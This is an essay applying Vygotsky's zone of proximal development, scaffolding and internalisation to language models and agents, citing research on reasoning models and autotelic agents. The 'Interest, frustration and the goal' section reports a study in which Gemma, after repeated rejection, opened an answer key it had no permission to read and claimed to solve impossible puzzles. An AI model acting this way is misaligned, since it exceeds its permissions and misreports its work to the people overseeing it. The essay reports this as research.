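Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, came close to running this test. They first compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, with that of DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same size without that training. On 8,262 problems, R1's reasoning was 34 percentage points more likely to contain questions followed by their answers, after adjusting for length. They then trained small models on puzzles such as Countdown, where the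 player combines given numbers to reach a target. Although the reward covered only correct answers and formatting, the models' reasoning began to include self-questioning and shifts in viewpoint. Copies first trained on conversation-like reasoning improved faster than copies first trained on monologues, mostly in the early stages.

So reasoning in the form of a conversation seems to help a model learn faster at first. But Musat and colleagues predict better performance on unfamiliar problems, which is a different benefit. The models also picked up this way of reasoning without talking to anyone. Their original training text contained many conversations, so perhaps they internalised other people's, whereas in Vygotsky's theory a child internalises their own conversations.

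### One skill or the whole child

In Chaiklin's reading, the zone concerns new mental functions that reorganise how a child thinks. A small model that learns to write better GPU kernels has learned a skill, and Chaiklin would not count that as development, just as he would not count learning to type.

The best case for the comparison comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and develops many abilities together. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research that compared a model at successive points in its training with human brains. The model first represented features typical of children's language, and later represented features that researchers can identify only in adults. The review suggests that the structure of language may push any learner along a similar path.

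Learning order alone is weak evidence of reorganisation, since almost anything that learns a language will learn the simple parts first. The review also cites experiments in which models played children of different ages and used more complex language when playing older children. This evidence is much weaker still, because the model is only imitating a child and its weights don't change with the simulated age.

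The zone of proximal development requires a more capable partner who helps during development itself. Pretraining is the stage of a language model's training that looks most like development, but nobody watches the model then and adjusts the help it gets. Some later stages do have a partner, such as AutoScaffold's teacher, but they mostly improve particular skills.

In Vygotsky's example, a child who gains deliberate control through writing can use it in other subjects. A researcher could look for the equivalent in a model by helping it check its work in household games, then seeing whether it starts checking its work in maths without help there. AutoScaffold's students improved on search questions from sets they had not trained on, but those were more tasks of the same kind.

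### Interest, frustration and the goal

Much of the tutor's work in Wood, Bruner and Ross's study concerned the children's willingness to do the task. She had to recruit their interest, keep them working toward the goal and control their frustration. Recruiting interest has no clear counterpart in a model, which starts on a task when prompted.

Some language models write as if they were upset, even though frustration might seem to have no counterpart in a model. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks that included impossible number puzzles, and rejected every answer. Another model scored the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, the average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and some replies turned into capital letters and rows of sad faces. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations scored 5 or higher,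 compared with fewer than 1% for the models that were not from Google.

Reassurance helped a little, as it would with a child. When the prompts told Gemma that tricky puzzles were just part of the process, its average frustration score in shorter conversations fell from 4.3 to 2. Training helped far more: after one pass through 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies, the share of replies scoring 5 or higher dropped from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss on tests of maths and reasoning. A child can't be trained this way, so a tutor has to manage the child's frustration in every lesson, whereas a developer may be able to remove most of a model's beforehand.

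The frustration would still matter if it changed what a model did. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, rejected Gemma's answers seven times and then gave it a chance to misbehave, for instance by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle or opening an answer key it had no permission to read. It misbehaved 65% of the time, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from opening the answer key. Rejection did not make it worse at correcting arithmetic errors.

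After seven rejections, a model also has evidence that its methods aren't working, which might make it more likely to use the answer key even without anything like frustration. However, internal measurements of frustration predicted the rule-breaking even after the researchers controlled for the number of rejections. How frustrated the replies sounded did not predict it, and artificially strengthening the model's internal signal for desperation did not reproduce it. Jhaveri and colleagues call this last result weak evidence against a causal role, because their changes to the signal were small. They tested only Gemma, so a designer who uses another model should check whether it reacts to rejection before writing encouragement into its prompts.

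Keeping a child to the goal has a much clearer counterpart in language agents. An agent that opens the answer key will finish the task without solving the puzzle, like a child who makes one good pair of blocks and plays with that instead of building the pyramid. Agents also lose track of their goals over long conversations. Musat and colleagues cite a design in which one part of the agent tracks the overall goal while another does the work. The causes differ, since a child loses interest while an agent's prompt may have filled up with other things, but both need something to keep reminding them of the task.

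### When to take the help away

People eventually have to manage without help, in an exam or at work. *The Unspoken Crisis of Learning* (2025) warns that if AI help never fades, a student's zone of proximal development can turn into a "Zone of No Development", in which the student is comfortable but stops developing. The evidence for this is not strong, but the warning fits the results of Turkish students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot and then did worse in the exam.

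Unlike a child, an agent may never have to work alone. Its helper can be there for every task, so the main reason to withdraw help is usually the cost. Suppose a helper model adds 2 cents to each task, and training the smaller agent to manage without it would cost $500. The training pays for itself only after 25,000 tasks, so it makes sense to keep the helper permanently if the agent will do fewer. There can be other reasons to remove the help, such as an agent having to run on a phone with no connection, but these are also practical and unrelated to the agent's growth.

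Permanent help between agents is therefore not a failure to scaffold. Pea proposed using "scaffolding" only for support that fades, and describing support that stays as "distributed intelligence", meaning that the ability belongs to the person and the tool together. Distributed intelligence describes most multi-agent systems better than the terms "teacher" and "pupil" do.

People also rely on permanent help, so the contrast with them is not complete. Few teachers want to take calculators away from engineering students for good. Whether to withdraw a tool depends on whether the learner needs the ability without it, which is often the case for students but seldom for agents.

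Fading also shows whether help still has any effect, which is as useful for agents as for children. Advice that suited one model may be useless or harmful to its successor, and nobody will notice while the advice stays in the prompt. So it is worth running an agent without help from time to time, even if nobody intends it to work unaided.

### Hard tasks solved, easy tasks failed

Vygotsky measured the zone in years, so he needed tasks ordered by difficulty. A child who reaches the twelve-year-old level with help should also manage the tasks for nine-year-olds. Language models have often not followed such an order. Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, recalls that models could once add two and three but not 21,412,717 and three. Current models can do both, but strange gaps in ability have persisted even as many examples have been resolved.

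*The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) proposes that the gaps arise because models have acquired some complex abilities without the simpler ones from which those abilities grow in children. This may be why models can be so unreliable at things they seem to have mastered. The paper connects this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for small children are often hard for machines. If the proposal is right, a model that solves a hard problem might fail a slightly altered version because it lacks the simpler abilities that would support the skill.

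Researchers can avoid the need for levels by measuring the zone one question at a time, as Cui and Sachan do. But Vygotsky used the zone to predict what a child would be able to do next, and measuring it this way makes it much less useful for prediction. Knowing that a model can solve one question with examples gives little indication of whether it can solve the next, unless something connects the two.

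Another reply is that a model's abilities may follow a different order from ours. A researcher could rank tasks by how often similar models solve them, then count how often a model fails a task ranked easier than one it solves. If such failures were rare, it would make sense to assign levels to models, though a level would no longer correspond to an age. Children would show some of these failures too. Mental age is an overall figure, and two children with a mental age of eight may have solved quite different problems. Children and models differ here in degree, and the difference matters most when a designer assumes that a model that passes a hard test can also do easier work.

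### Wallis and "primitive thinking"

In *LLMs and the ZPD*, Peter Wallis accepts that language models are unlike schoolchildren and places them at an earlier stage of development. He argues that they do what Vygotsky's circle called "primitive thinking", which uses practices (familiar sequences of activity, such as catching a bus) and does not need symbols that stand for things.

He illustrates it with an interview from Soviet research in remote villages. The interviewer showed an illiterate peasant a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet, and asked which of them could share a name. The peasant would not leave out the log. Even after hearing that the other three were tools, he answered that without wood "we can't build anything". He was grouping the objects by the work people do with them.

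Wallis also built a simulated robot vacuum cleaner to show how far such thinking can go. It finds its way through a maze like this:

1. It has a set of built-in behaviours, such as going west, sleeping or eating.
2. It records which behaviours were available at each point and which one it carried out.
3. To choose its next move, it finds a remembered sequence that resembles recent events and ended in eating.
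4. It does whatever came next in that sequence.

The robot has no map and no stored picture of its goal. Wallis thinks language models work in a similar way on text. A model playing chess completes the record of a game, and the symbols it processes stand for moves, not for pieces on a board. According to Wallis, Google's search AI told people to put glue on pizza because it was carrying out the practice of convincing people, which it had learned from text, and had no experience of eating pizza.

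Children get beyond this stage in the zone of proximal development. In Wallis's example, a toddler called Amara wakes up and makes a noise like "duck", which might have been "yuk", about her nappy. Her grandfather takes it as a wish to see the ducks and takes her to the pond, so she learns that the noise leads to ducks. As with the baby who learns to point, the adult treats the child as meaning something before she does, and this is how she comes to mean it. Wallis thinks that models also need to learn symbolic thinking, and that people pass it on through interaction. When a model fails, he would look for a missing "cognitive tool", such as the method for adding large numbers, instead of adding another "guard rail".

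The simulation shows that a simple program can run a maze by completing sequences, but not that language models work this way, and Wallis offers no experiment on one. His account of chess can be tested directly, because a model that only completes lists of moves should have no internal record of where the pieces are. Researchers have found such a record in small language models trained only on transcripts of Othello and chess games, and editing it changed the moves the models chose. This is a serious problem for the claim that these models represent only sequences.

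The claim about interaction also fits language models poorly. The models in the Countdown experiment learned a useful tool, self-questioning, from a reward for correct answers, without a partner. Models became good at adding large numbers without anyone like Amara's grandfather. People treat a chatbot's words as meaningful, as he does hers, but in ordinary use the chatbot learns nothing from this.

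Wallis's advice about failures is more useful than his theory. He gives the example of a model that knows Charles is a king, and knows how to help customers with a website, but would do badly at helping King Charles use a health service website. A rule against rudeness to kings would fix only that case. It would be better to study how people handle such conversations and give the model what they use. This advice is good whether or not the model thinks in symbols.

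### Agents that learn to talk themselves through a task

*Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) discusses "autotelic" agents, which set their own goals and learn by pursuing them, as children do when they play. It notes that such agents, left alone in a simulated world, tend to invent goals much like what they have already experienced. It proposes placing them among people and other agents who describe, explain and advise, and training them to produce that language for themselves.

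They found four kinds of early example:

- Agents that describe what they have just done, as a parent might.
- Agents that break a task into steps and follow their own instructions.
- Agents that produce explanations, which has helped them learn about causes.
- Agents that make up new goals.

IMAGINE, an agent of the last kind, hears descriptions of things it has done and recombines the words into new goals. For instance, after hearing about grasping a blue object and putting a green one on the table, it could set itself the goal of putting a blue one on the table. It can then practise something that nobody has described to it. Colas and colleagues report that inventing goals this way led to better-organised exploration and helped the agent cope with new combinations of words.

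This comes closer to internalisation than a hint in a prompt does. Another party first supplied the descriptions, the agent then produced its own, and training had changed the agent itself. The agent could generate the help, not just perform better after receiving it. AutoScaffold's students have not yet been tested on this.

But the partner in IMAGINE only gives descriptions. It does not give more help after a failure and has no help to withdraw later, so the agent internalises language without scaffolding. Colas and colleagues also admit that existing agents internalise only a few kinds of language, and that most pursue goals lasting a single short episode. They don't claim to have built an agent that develops as a child does.

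Part of the proposal is also out of date. An agent built on a language model can already break a task into steps without ever having had a partner of its own, because its training text is full of plans. Colas and colleagues foresaw some of this and suggested that agents could consult language models as imperfect records of human culture, for example only when stuck. Similarly, the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* that a language model could serve as the inner speech of a larger system.

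That leaves open whether an agent's own social history adds anything. An experiment could test this with two agents that have the same body, the same world and the same language model for planning. One would spend time with a partner who describes and advises, and would train on what it heard, while the other would practise alone for the same time. If both then did equally well on new tasks without the partner, internalising social exchanges would be unnecessary, at least for those tasks.

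### Which ideas still change a design

A borrowed idea is useful if taking it seriously would change what a designer builds. By that standard, most of the terms can either guide a design or only label it, depending on how the designer uses them.

| Idea | What it tells a designer to do | When it is only a label |
|---|---|---|
| Zone of proximal development | Test the learner with and without each kind of help, and give help where it makes the most difference | When it means tasks of medium difficulty, or a limit based only on unaided scores |
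| Contingency | Choose the next piece of help from the last result | When help follows a fixed timetable |
| Fading | For a person, plan how the help will end. For an agent, remove it now and then and see what changes | When the support is permanent |
| Keeping to the goal | Bring the task back into view during long work | When it means praise added to a prompt out of habit |
| Internalisation | Check whether the learner now produces the help for itself | When it means any gain that lasts |
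| Development | Look for gains in other abilities that nobody taught | When it means a higher score on the task in training |

The concepts in the first three rows require little similarity between a child and a model, because they apply to any learner whose results change with help and can be measured with and without it. Internalisation requires more similarity, and IMAGINE meets that requirement only to a small extent. Development requires the most. For now, the term is only a label when applied to language models, because the training experiments measured gains only on the tasks used in training or closely related ones.
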